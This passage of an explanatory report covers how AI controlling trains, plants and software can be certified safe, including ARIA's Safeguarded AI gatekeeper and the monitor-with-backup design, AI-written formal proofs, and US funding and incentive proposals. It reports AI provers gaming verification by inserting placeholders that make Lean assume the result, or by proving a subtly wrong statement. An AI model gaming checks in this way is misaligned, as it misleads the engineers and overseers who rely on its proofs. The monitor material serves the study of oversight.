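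This makes the specification much easier to write, because engineers can define a zone above the rails and require the train to stop if something is in it. The low speed also helps. Braking steadily at 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 60 metres to stop from 40 km/h and almost a kilometre from 160 km/h, so fast trains would need sensors that can detect small objects much further away. Even for the slow trains, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025) claims only that the combination of lidar, radar, cameras and ultrasound could meet SIL 1 "conceptually".

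By September 2026 a Siemens train had driven itself from the sidings to a platform at a test centre, braking for obstacles on the way. A second train, on the Stuttgart suburban network, carried a Bosch detection system in shadow mode, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026). The system recorded what it would have done while a driver stayed in control. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* says the project proved that such trains are technically feasible, but approval is still to come. After an automatic stop, a person in the control centre has to decide what happens next. A snowstorm could stop many trains at once and flood the centre with requests, as San Francisco's power cut did to Waymo's staff.

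Shadow mode could eventually supply the evidence that learned detection lacks, because the driver is there to prevent accidents when the system makes mistakes. A thousand trains running day and night could collect the 30 million hours needed for SIL 3 in about three and a half years, if the system had no dangerous misses. The railway would have to keep the software unchanged throughout and identify every obstacle the system missed, including any the driver also missed. It would also need enough data from snow, fog and darkness to cover the conditions in which several channels might fail together.

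AI has a modest role in the next German project. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* (2025) describes a system for depots in which a person drives the train remotely and obstacle detection uses AI "as a support system". The government is contributing €17 million, and the partners plan to test and validate the system on trains in 2028.

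## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The operator of the Paris metro could demand a proof because engineers wrote the signalling software from a specification. In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research agency, set out to make similar proofs possible for AI that controls physical systems such as electricity grids. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. But less than two years after the programme began, ARIA dropped its plan to test the idea in industry and made cybersecurity the priority.

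### The original design

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, starts from the weaknesses of the usual safety tests for AI. Evaluations put a finite list of questions to a model, and red teams, which try to make the model misbehave, have time for only so many attempts. If neither finds a problem, the model may still do something dangerous with an input that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a limit on the probability of harm that would hold for every starting condition within a stated range. Supporters call this approach "guaranteed safe AI".

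The design begins with a mathematical model of the plant and its surroundings. For a storage tank, the model would describe how fast liquid can flow in, how quickly the outlet valve responds, and how both affect the level. Engineers can give a probability for some events, such as a pump failure. For others they can give only a range, such as a demand for liquid between zero and a stated maximum. The guarantee has to hold for the worst case in that range. AI would help write the model, but teams of people would have to audit it because everything else in the design depends on it.

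The next step is to specify acceptable risk in the same mathematical terms. Dalrymple's example is an upper limit on the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing.

A general-purpose AI model then helps train a neural network to control the plant, and searches for a proof that this controller meets the specification. It provides the proof as a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication.

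A small program checks the certificate. The program is simple enough for people to verify thoroughly, so they do not have to trust the AI that found the certificate. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to deceive them, the certificate should fail the check. Once the controller is in use, a runtime monitor watches it and can switch to a backup controller that performs less well but is safe in more situations.

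Dalrymple called the arrangement a "gatekeeper" and planned to demonstrate it in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full use would be worth billions of pounds. The demonstration was also meant to influence how governments and companies compete over AI. A simple game-theory model in the thesis assumes that people expected the safe route to take 30 years of research and to deliver only 3% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. With those expectations, nobody would want to agree to take it. If a successful programme changed them to 13 years and 6%, agreeing would become rational. The numbers are illustrative, but the model explains why ARIA cared about more than the savings at any one plant.

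### A certificate worked by hand

One kind of certificate, a barrier function, is simple enough to check on paper. Suppose that the level x in a tank must stay between 2 and 8 metres, and that the target is 5. The controller moves the level back towards the target, and it pushes harder the further away the level is. Changes in supply and demand, called d, can meanwhile raise or lower the level by up to 1 metre per hour. The model of the tank is:

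dx/dt = d − 0.5(x − 5), where d can be anything from −1 to 1

A simulation could try thousands of patterns of supply and demand, but there are infinitely many. The certificate covers them all with one function:

B(x) = (x − 5)² − 9

B is negative inside the safe range, zero at its two limits and positive outside. The checker has to confirm that B is negative at the start and that B is always falling when it equals zero. If both are true, the tank's level can never leave the safe range, because the level changes continuously and B would have to rise through zero to become positive.

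The rate of change of B is 2(x − 5) × dx/dt, and the checker needs it only at the two limits:

| Level | Controller's effect | Worst disturbance | Level changes by | B changes by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m | −1.5 m per hour | +1 m per hour | −0.5 m per hour | −3 per hour |
| 2 m | +1.5 m per hour | −1 m per hour | +0.5 m per hour | −3 per hour |

B decreases in both rows, so if the model is right, a tank that starts at 5 metres will always stay between 2 and 8 metres, which no amount of failure-free operation could prove.

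A neural network could replace the controller's formula without making the check much harder. The checker would only have to confirm that the network lowers the level by more than 1 metre per hour at 8 metres and raises it by more than 1 metre per hour at 2 metres. Its behaviour between those levels affects its efficiency but not this property. But real plants have many variables. If the safe range depends on level, pressure and temperature together, its edge is a surface with infinitely many points, so the checker needs solvers like those researchers used on the collision-avoidance networks.

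Nobody can simply guess a suitable B for such a plant, so researchers train a second neural network to act as the barrier function. They adjust it until it meets the conditions at a sample of states, and a solver then searches for a state where it fails. Any such state is added to the training examples, and the process repeats until the solver proves that no failures remain. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann calls the resulting networks neural certificates and argues that checking one takes far less computation than finding it. The check can still require a lot of computation because the solver has to analyse a neural network.

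Where disturbances are random, an absolute guarantee may be impossible, but a certificate can limit the probability of failure. One kind of certificate uses a supermartingale, here a function V of the plant's state that is never negative, is at least 1 in every dangerous state, and never rises on average. V behaves like the money of a gambler in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 and cannot borrow has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching £1,000. Similarly, if V starts at 0.001, the plant has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever reaching a dangerous state. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists research at the University of Birmingham on such certificates.

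### A monitor with a backup controller

Some AI controllers are too complicated to certify. Engineers can instead prove that the monitor and backup controller keep the plant safe whatever the AI does.

In the tank example, the formula above can serve as the backup. Suppose the monitor reads the level every six minutes, and the AI and the disturbances together can move it by at most 4 metres per hour, or 0.4 metres between readings. If the monitor hands control to the backup whenever the level is above 7.6 metres or below 2.4, the level cannot pass 8 or 2 before the next reading, and the backup will bring it back. The AI can take any action in the remaining 5.2 metres of the 6-metre range.

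The result depends heavily on how often the monitor reads the level. With a reading every half hour, the level could move 2 metres between readings, so the monitor could safely leave the AI in control only between 4 and 6 metres. With a reading every hour, it could not safely do so at any level. A guard for a fast system, such as a grid whose frequency can collapse within seconds, therefore has to be much quicker than one for a tank.

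Dalrymple also wanted the monitor to check whether incoming data agree with the mathematical model. If the valve is wide open and the level is still rising faster than the model allows, some assumption must be wrong. Adelard's doubts about monitors meant to detect unfamiliar inputs apply less here, because comparing one measured rate with a stated limit is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar camera image. The monitor may still detect the problem too late to prevent an accident.

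### When the model of the world is wrong

Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, two critics of guaranteed safe AI, mainly object that the model of the world may be wrong. In the tank example, if supply and demand can raise the level by 2 metres per hour instead of the assumed 1, and do so for long enough, the level will settle at 9 metres. The certificate will still pass every check, because the checker does not examine that assumption. The valve might also stick, or the gauge might give a false reading. Engineers can add these possibilities to the model, but they cannot prove that they have thought of everything.

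The objection is strongest when the required failure rate is very low. A certificate that limits dangerous failures to one in a billion hours needs a model that is right about events that rare. Suppose a plant has ten years of records, about 88,000 hours, in which the disturbance never exceeded 1 metre per hour. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that a larger disturbance happens less than about once in 29,000 hours, which falls short of even SIL 1. The proof was supposed to avoid the need for very long tests, but checking the model against the world requires very long measurements.

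Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by using physical limits instead of records. If the inlet pipe can't carry enough liquid to raise the level by more than 1 metre per hour, the assumption holds however short the records are. A cautious limit like this makes the guarantee more trustworthy, but it also means the controller has to allow for disturbances that may never happen.

Dalrymple's thesis partly answers the critics. It restricts early uses to systems that experts can measure in enough detail, whose science they largely agree on, and whose behaviour does not depend on tiny differences in starting conditions. It also proposes using ranges where the probabilities are unknown, having people audit the model, and relying on the monitor and backup when reality departs from the model.

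These answers are good for a tank or a distillation column, whose physics engineers have long understood. They are less convincing for some other uses on Dalrymple's list, such as epidemics, whose course depends on how millions of people react. They are weakest for the programme's largest ambition, which was to make superhuman AI safe to use, because such an AI might cause harm in ways that nobody had included in the model.

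For heavy industry, the critics' objection is a reason to examine the assumptions behind the proofs rather than to reject the proofs. The engineers on Line 14 also relied on assumptions about their trains and track. A certificate at least replaces the vague question of whether a neural network will behave safely with narrower questions about flows, valves and gauges that the plant's own engineers can investigate. It adds little if there are too many of these questions or if nobody can answer some of them.

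### How ARIA changed course

ARIA had set aside £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, for specialised machine learning. It planned to give the money to one non-profit, which would have adapted leading AI models to write models of the world, find certificates and train controllers. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, up to five teams had received funding to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the award and moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

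Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous 12 months was more capable than Dalrymple had expected. Commercial models would soon have many of the skills the programme was about to pay for, so a dedicated team had become much less valuable. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would probably not have found any of the proposals good enough.

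ARIA next cancelled the second phase of its work on applications in industry, in early 2026. In the first phase, it had funded teams to study what users needed and draft models by hand. The second phase was to build AI for real physical systems, with numerical guarantees of safety. ARIA let the existing teams finish and considered extra money for a few that had done exceptionally well.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main web page, gives a reason that has little to do with industry. The second phase was meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a gatekeeper instead of an open-ended chat service, and so greatly reduce the risk of misuse. This assumed that developers might keep the most dangerous models from the public, and ARIA concluded that they would not. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, adds that an international agreement on gatekeepers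 had become less likely, so the programme would help society withstand attacks instead.

ARIA also wanted faster results. Researchers can test a new piece of security software within weeks, whereas the Yokkaichi controller ran for a year after its first live test before the owner adopted it. Meanwhile, AI was making cyberattacks cheaper and more common.

The first phase produced mostly preparatory work, judging by the one project that ARIA highlights. The SAILS team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug companies' supply chains. It then built a library of mathematical models of those supply chains, chose the most promising uses of AI, and began working with industrial partners. This should make a later trial more realistic, but it does not test the design, which would require running a controller with a certificate in an actual supply chain. ARIA's programme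 page describes no such controller in a supply chain, or in energy or transport, the industrial fields where early uses were expected in the original thesis.

The reason for cancelling the £18 million award has held up well, because general-purpose AI models have since become good at writing proofs. That reason does not justify cancelling the industrial phase. Better AI can find a certificate for a tank, but it can't learn from published text how often a particular plant's valve sticks. Someone has to measure that, and commercial AI developers have little reason to do it for one plant. ARIA's own argument about what the market would provide anyway therefore supports keeping the industrial trials. Its case for dropping them rests on the urgency of cyberattacks and its change of strategy towards the risks of advanced AI, and people can reasonably disagree about how much priority to give each.

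ARIA may return to industry. Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport and industrial processes as later targets, and leaves open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. But the programme is due to end that year, which would leave little time for a trial in a working plant.

### Why cybersecurity came first

ARIA could point to an earlier success in cybersecurity, a programme called HACMS run by the American defence research agency DARPA. HACMS paid researchers to build vehicle control software with mathematical proofs of security. The software was tested on real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries a crew, and withstood sustained attacks by red teams. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive after the November 2025 decision.

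One of the proved components was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. If attackers take over one program, such as the camera software, the microkernel can stop them from reaching the flight controls. The same isolation can prevent a faulty or hijacked AI model from interfering with the program that monitors it.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, estimates that verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years. At that rate, one person verifies about a line and a half per working day, and a program of a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years. Proving the CompCert compiler correct took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA hopes that AI can reduce this effort enough for companies to verify much larger systems.

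The call offered £20 million. ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams, typically of two to four people each, and one red team to attack what they built. A team of four on the longest contract, 15 months, can do five person-years of work, less than a fifth of what seL4 took. It also has up to about £200,000 for computing in each eight-week cycle. The team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and the red team then attacks it for one week. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and agree on their next target with ARIA.

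ARIA includes a red team because the specification may be incomplete, and attackers may use a route that nobody considered. Critics find the same weakness in models of the physical world, but it is easier to manage in software. ARIA argues that an attack over a network has to work by sending bits to a program, so engineers can in principle describe everything the program might do with them. However, in its call, ARIA attributes only 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks to such methods. The rest comes from attacks that also rely on methods like tricking employees or tampering with suppliers, which a correct program doesn't prevent.

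By October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than it had planned. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is inviting further proposals, with a first deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

None of this makes an AI controller more reliable, but heavy industry could still benefit, because a certified shutdown system can't protect a plant if an attacker can reach that system and switch it off. Power grids and water systems now use the internet for connections that once had their own wires. In the November 2025 interview, Dalrymple's preferred demonstration was a firewall with a proof of its security, which could protect such connections. The call similarly favours components that operators can add to old equipment without redesigning it.

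ARIA also requires the teams to publish their specifications and proofs. This is a useful condition for a public funder to impose because it lets a regulator or buyer repeat the check instead of relying on the supplier. Ammann points out that an outsider also needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the installed system and not to another version.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

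For decades, verified software was rare because proofs took so much work to write. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) calls this effort a bigger obstacle than any limitation of the theory. It found that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex wrote proofs about software better than earlier systems that surrounded a language model with specialised search tools. Dalrymple had predicted this when ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award.

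ARIA's call cites a 2025 benchmark in which, for each of 12,504 specifications, language models had to write a program and a proof that it was correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, 44% in a version of Rust, and 27% in Lean, a more general language for mathematical proofs. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, describes how AI helped to verify a safety check for the programming language Move in 27 working days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months, or four to five times as long.

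*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes how an AI system called Gauss wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prize-winning proofs about the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Gauss started from a detailed human-written outline for 8 dimensions, but worked from the original paper for 24.

The largest example so far concerns Signal, a widely used messaging service. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used a team of AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove important security properties of Signal's encryption code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, though the summary of DeepMind's announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, says only "over three million". At CompCert's rate, 6.5 million lines would have taken about 390 person-years. The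 comparison is rough because AI may write longer proofs than necessary, but no company would have paid for anything close to that much human work.

Lean checks the 6.5 million lines of proof, so people do not need to read them. People do need to get right the lines, about 26,000 in all, that describe the required security properties and the behaviour of the processor's instructions. The proof also covers the machine code that runs on the device, so a compiler error could not invalidate it. British nuclear regulators ask for separate evidence about compilers, and a proof of this kind could supply much of it.

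*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists several things the proof does not cover, including group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation and side-channel attacks, in which someone learns a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes. A user's private messages could therefore be exposed even if DeepMind's proof is correct.

An AI under pressure to produce a proof may also cheat. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. This is easy to catch, since Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. A correct proof of the wrong statement is much harder to notice. When AI models translated problems into Lean for a 2025 benchmark, automated checks of the translations' meaning rejected most of those that Lean had accepted,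 and experts then found more errors.

The same thing could happen with the tank. An engineer asks for a proof that the level stays below 8 metres, and the AI writes "the measured level stays below 8 metres". The proof succeeds, but it doesn't cover what happens when the gauge sticks. As proofs become easier to produce, a growing share of the remaining mistakes will be of this type, and engineers will have to spend more time on specifications. Ammann expects this and is funding tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. AI can also help, for example by describing situations that a specification permits and asking the engineer whether they are acceptable.

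Signal's engineers had an advantage over plant engineers because the world model for encryption software mostly describes a processor, which people designed to follow fixed rules and which is the same in millions of devices. Even a processor is not easy to model. ARIA notes that the official descriptions run to hundreds of pages of ordinary prose and contain ambiguities. A model of a chemical plant has to account for pipes that corrode, raw materials that vary and staff who take shortcuts, and it may be useless for a neighbouring plant. AI that writes proofs a hundred times faster does not make conditions such as corrosion easier to measure.

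Cheaper proofs will therefore probably help industry first with the conventional software around the AI. Monitors, backup controllers and shutdown systems are small programs with clear requirements that engineers already know how to specify. Until now, many companies could not justify the cost of proving such software correct, and the railway engineers who did prove theirs had to guide thousands of proofs by hand. If AI takes over that work, a plant owner could have this software proved correct for much less money. The owner would still have to find out how the plant behaves near its limits, work that ARIA's cancelled industrial phase could have paid for.

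## American proposals to pay for reliable AI

ARIA cancelled its £18 million machine-learning award because commercial AI models were improving so quickly. In a March 2026 report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi argues that these improvements will not make AI reliable enough for safety-critical systems, and that the US government should spend about $1.5 billion on a different kind of AI. Other writers would let companies choose the technology and reward those that make their AI safer.

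Carchidi proposes spending $1.5 billion on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules or logic. Federal agencies would spend $200 million in the first year and more in each of the next four. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, would also set up an institute for one application of neuro-symbolic AI. The institute would get $80 million to $100 million over five years, four or five times as much as such institutes usually receive.

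Two working groups would advise the government. One would spend three to six months working out how to evaluate neuro-symbolic systems for safety-critical use. The other would take a month to decide whether to develop "autonomy readiness levels", a scale of how ready a system is to act on its own.

The National Science and Technology Council's *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026) puts the president's 2026 request for AI research at $2.8 billion. The first-year funding Carchidi proposes would equal about 7% of that.

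### What the rules guarantee and what they cannot

Carchidi argues for neuro-symbolic AI on the grounds that it combines two kinds of system with opposite strengths. A neural network can handle varied inputs, such as photographs, but fails unpredictably. A symbolic system follows rules that people wrote, so it is accurate and consistent within a narrow field but useless outside it.

Consider an invented example, a tank whose drain valve has a hand lever but no electrical sensor. Before a pump fills the tank, a camera photographs the lever and a neural network estimates the probability that the valve is closed. A written rule then makes the decision:

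start the pump only if the network is at least 99% sure the drain valve is closed, the level is below 80%, and nobody has a permit to work on the tank

The symbolic part lets engineers prove that the pump never starts while the records show a work permit, whatever the network outputs. It also lets them see which condition stopped the pump and change a value from 80% to 75% without retraining.

The drain valve has no such guarantee. Engineers can prove that the pump starts only when the network reports a closed valve, but not that the valve is closed. Suppose staff try to start the pump ten times a day, the valve is open on one attempt in 100, and the network reports an open valve as closed, with high confidence, one time in 100. The pump then runs with the drain open about once in 1,000 days, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. If running the pump with the drain open is dangerous, that rate is four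 times the upper limit of SIL 1, even though the rule works correctly every time.

Rules can help by bringing in other evidence. Suppose another rule stops the pump when a flow meter detects liquid in the drain pipe, and the meter works 99 times in 100. The rate falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, within the SIL 2 range. But the improvement comes from the flow meter, which a conventional controller could use too. A position switch on the valve would make the network unnecessary. Neuro-symbolic AI is more useful for tasks no simple sensor can do, such as recognising a person on a railway track, but safety then depends even more on the learned part.

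Some designs combine the two parts more closely. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, gives the example of DeepProbLog, which trains neural networks and probabilistic rules together. In its best-known demonstration, the network is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum. If the sum is 17, the rule for addition implies that the digits are 8 and 9, so the network learns to read digits that nobody has labelled individually. This can reduce the training data needed, but it does not limit how often the network misreads a digit.

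Grosof manages CLARA, a DARPA programme that aims to make such combinations verifiable. Every answer must come with an automatic proof that people can follow. But the combined system only has to match the error rate of the best existing system, and it has to make correct decisions more often than a conventionally built one. If the best existing system misread one valve in 100, a system that misread one in 110 could meet these targets while giving a valid proof for each wrong decision.

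Another obstacle is the amount of computation required. To reason exactly about 600 uncertain statements, a program may need a probability for each of the 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, a number with more than 180 digits. Grosof explains that dividing the statements into 60 groups of ten reduces this to 60 × 2¹⁰, or about 61,000. One way to do this is to treat the groups as independent, which is risky in a plant because a single power cut can affect all of them.

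### Whether mainstream models will stay below the bar

Carchidi cites planning tests of earlier language models, their simple mistakes, and research on how unstable test scores are. In one study, GPT-4o's best and worst scores on a general-knowledge test differed by 45.6% when researchers changed only the character that separated the example questions.

In another study, researchers trained three small models to find routes through a grid and write out their steps. The best one had learned from steps the researchers had deliberately corrupted. The steps a model writes out may therefore not explain its answer, so an assessor can't treat them as a record of how it reached a decision.

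Carchidi draws on Mary Cummings, a defence analyst, to explain this unreliability. The US military grades new technology on nine technology readiness levels. Levels 1 to 3 cover basic research, 4 to 6 cover testing in increasingly realistic conditions, and 7 to 9 run from a working prototype to actual use. Drones had 30 years of military research and development, but Cummings argues that generative AI had none and went to market without going through levels 4 to 6.

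This evidence shows that the models of 2022 to 2025 were unreliable, but we can infer little from it about later ones. Carchidi saw no sign that research on language models was heading in the right direction. But Gemini 3.1 Pro has since solved more planning problems than the best conventional planner, and Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved, though slowly. The limits of testing are a better reason for pessimism, but they apply just as much to the learned part of a neuro-symbolic system.

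Commercial developers are also working on hybrids. Google DeepMind's work on Signal was neuro-symbolic AI under a broad definition, because neural networks wrote the proofs and a symbolic program checked them. This supports Carchidi's view that hybrids are promising, but it weakens the argument that government has to pay for them. Public money would make more difference if it paid for measuring how industrial equipment fails.

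### Four objections

Carchidi replies to people who think machine learning will always make errors and that engineers should therefore isolate it from the rest of a system. The reply is that a component with too many errors threatens the whole system, and that isolating it removes much of its value. The Yokkaichi controller is a counterexample to both points. The National Academies committee, whose report Carchidi relies on, also accepts imperfect components. The reply is stronger for obstacle detection, where the AI itself performs the safety function.

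A second objection is that government should not shift money to an unproven technique. Carchidi answers that it would hardly need to, since private companies will keep funding mainstream AI, and that neural networks were once a long shot too. The NSF supported John Hopfield's research in the 1980s, long before it won a Nobel Prize. But this example is selective, because people remember the long shots that succeeded. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which ran from 1983 to 1993, relied heavily on symbolic AI. According to Carchidi, critics warned in 1984 that AI systems would behave inappropriately in situations nobody had anticipated, which is still a problem for anyone who writes rules.

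Carchidi's best argument is that it is unwise to depend entirely on one kind of AI. This is a reason to fund several alternatives rather than only one. Carchidi partly accepts this and would let the evaluation group include researchers who do not call their work neuro-symbolic, provided they do not rely too heavily on data. A programme open to any method that could meet a stated failure rate would be a broader hedge, and researchers would have no reason to relabel their work to qualify. But the Paris metro operator could demand proofs only because it had supported one method for years. If neuro-symbolic AI needs similar support, a general competition might end before neuro-symbolic methods were ready.

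A country gains little in heavy industry from AI that its plants cannot get approved, so the objection some people raise, that safety-critical uses distract from competition with China, is weak there. Carchidi's reply to the objection is that nobody would accept air travel if one flight in five crashed.

The last objection is that AI is unlike other technologies and needs different treatment. Carchidi thinks it seems so different because companies released it before anyone understood it well. In any case, a pressure limit exists to protect the people near a vessel, so it should be the same whether a person, a conventional controller or an AI operates the valve.

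### What Washington already funds

DARPA has already run a smaller version of Carchidi's plan. Its ANSR programme asked researchers to integrate symbolic reasoning deeply with machine learning for military systems. In Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), Carchidi gives its budget as $9.6 million for 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026, about $47 million in total. The article describes ANSR's goals but gives no results. The government should find out what ANSR achieved before it spends about 32 times as much on the same idea.

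A second DARPA programme, AIQ, seeks mathematical guarantees about generative AI itself. In its call for proposals, DARPA acknowledged that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can do "do not currently exist". Some teams develop theories that predict how a model will perform, and the software company Kitware tests those predictions on full-size models. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports a contract worth $3.7 million and lists one workshop paper, on how to document evaluations. If AIQ succeeds, mainstream models might come with proven limits on their errors, which would weaken the case for neuro-symbolic AI. It therefore makes sense to fund both approaches.

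Carchidi cites AIQ and another programme, ASIMOV, as military precedents for autonomy readiness levels. ASIMOV examines whether autonomous weapons can follow human ethical norms. DARPA (2024) awarded seven contracts for it, and the programme's manager said that nobody knew whether the goal was possible. The New Republic reports a budget of $5 million, with $22 million to follow in 2025.

Much of this is irrelevant to a refinery, but industry could use ASIMOV's idea of rating the difficulty of a situation separately from the ability of the system. An agent ready to schedule pump inspections may not be ready to restart a refinery, so giving it a single readiness level would mislead buyers.

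A readiness level also measures testing progress rather than failure rate. An agent might reach the top level after a year without a dangerous failure, but by the 3/n rule, that record shows only that its dangerous failure rate is below 34 times the SIL 1 limit. Autonomy readiness levels would be useful to industry only if each one specified operating conditions and a failure rate.

Civilian research has received modest sums. In 2023 the NSF announced $10.9 million in grants through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme for university research on the safety of learned systems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) describes a joint programme that the NSF and DARPA introduced in June 2026. University teams will work on 15 research challenges about understanding AI, controlling it and protecting it from attack. One aim is to produce strong, verifiable evidence that a model's behaviour stays within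 limits.

AI Forge is the closest the US government has come to Carchidi's proposal, although it carries out a White House plan from July 2025 that predates Carchidi's report. It has a military purpose and does not favour neuro-symbolic AI. Its organisers consulted AI companies and defence and intelligence agencies, so the challenges may not reflect what plant operators need. Carchidi's proposed evaluation group has a similar gap, because its members would be researchers, and none would have to represent the regulators who must accept the evidence.

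### Paying for safety instead of research

Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes rewarding companies for safety instead of ordering them to provide it. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks Congress is unlikely to pass strict rules while it sees AI as a race with China, but might agree to tax credits and purchasing preferences. The table sets these beside some other incentives:

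| Incentive | Who gets what | What someone must measure | How to game it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Developers pay less tax if they do safety research | Spending on safety research | Relabel other research | A general research credit exists; Arbel proposes one for AI safety |
| Usage tax credit | Customers pay less tax if they use certified AI | Whether the AI meets the criteria | Train the AI for the test | Energy-efficient products; proposed for AI |
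| Purchasing preference | Safer developers get priority for government contracts | A developer's safety practices | Follow good practice only where inspectors look | Proposed by Arbel |
| Advance purchase commitment | A developer gets a guaranteed sale if its product passes a test | Performance against a target | Retake the test until lucky | COVID-19 vaccines |
| Insurance | Owners of safer systems pay lower premiums | Likelihood and cost of accidents | Hide near misses | Some companies sell AI insurance |
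| Liability | Victims get compensation from whoever is responsible | Cause of the harm | Blame a supplier | Already covers many safety-critical systems |

Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of new drugs. Before the Act, the companies had plenty of money but spent it elsewhere, and Arbel sees the same problem at AI companies. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but later gave the team only 1 to 2%.

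The comparison is imperfect because a drug has to pass clinical trials before anyone can sell it, whereas a safety research credit would pay for research whether or not it made any product safer. Arbel acknowledges that safety research is hard to distinguish from general improvement, and has designed audits to deal with this. But companies could claim the credit for work they had already planned, without the elaborate schemes that Arbel thinks would be irrational for a modest credit. The credit would be easier to audit if it covered only the costs of testing a particular industrial use, such as collecting failure data or having outsiders review a safety case.

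Under the usage credit, customers might get back 10% of what they spend on certified AI. Arbel points out that American tax breaks for efficient appliances, cars and buildings led manufacturers in Korea, Japan and China to redesign their products. Those tax breaks worked partly because a laboratory can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, and the result will be roughly the same in any kitchen. The safety of an AI model depends much more on where it is used. Arbel's suggested criteria include resistance to attack and safeguards against misuse, but not the rate of dangerous failures. A plant could therefore receive the credit for a model that no assessor would approve for use with its equipment.

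Arbel also proposes an "AI Safety Charter", under which companies that lead on safety would get priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, access to government data and simpler regulatory compliance. Simpler compliance is a poor reward in safety-critical industries, because a company's good record with one product is weak evidence that its next one will be safe. The purchasing preference would also have limited reach, because most American chemical plants and refineries are private, although the federal government owns many dams and, through the Tennessee Valley Authority, some nuclear power stations.

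Prestige is another possible reward. Arbel suggests a presidential medal for AI safety and cites a workplace safety scheme whose members have about half as many injuries as the average for their industries. Some of that difference is probably because safer workplaces are more likely to join.

### Promising to buy what passes the test

Unlike the charter, which Arbel calls a market guarantee, an advance purchase commitment promises that someone will buy the product. The American government agreed to buy COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. It could similarly promise to buy an AI inspection system for its dams if the system missed fewer than one dangerous crack in 100. The developer would bear the cost of failure, and the government would not have to decide whether neuro-symbolic AI or another technique was best.

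By the 3/n rule, a system that found all 300 cracks in a test would qualify with 95% confidence. But developers could exploit this by retaking the test. A system that missed one crack in 75, which is worse than the target, would have a 1.8% chance of passing a single test and a 30% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent tests. The buyer would therefore have to limit the number of attempts and use new cracks each time.

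A commitment to buy suits modest reliability targets. Testing a crack detector, for example, would require hundreds of representative cracks, which would be difficult but possible to assemble. A commitment to buy a flight controller that fails less than once in a billion hours would be useless unless the government accepted a proof instead of a test, and the government would then have to write the specification that the proof must satisfy.

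### Insurance and liability

Insurers could also reward safer AI, as Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, argue. When insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, some owners installed new roofs to get a better price. The paper uses a simple formula for whether an AI investment is worth its risk:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − λ × standard deviation of the return

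Here λ measures how strongly a company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose that an AI controller saves a plant $2 million a year but could cause an accident costing $1 billion, and that λ is 0.05:

| Chance of an accident per year | Expected loss | Deduction for uncertainty | Risk-adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | +$1.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 million | $1.6 million | −$0.6 million |

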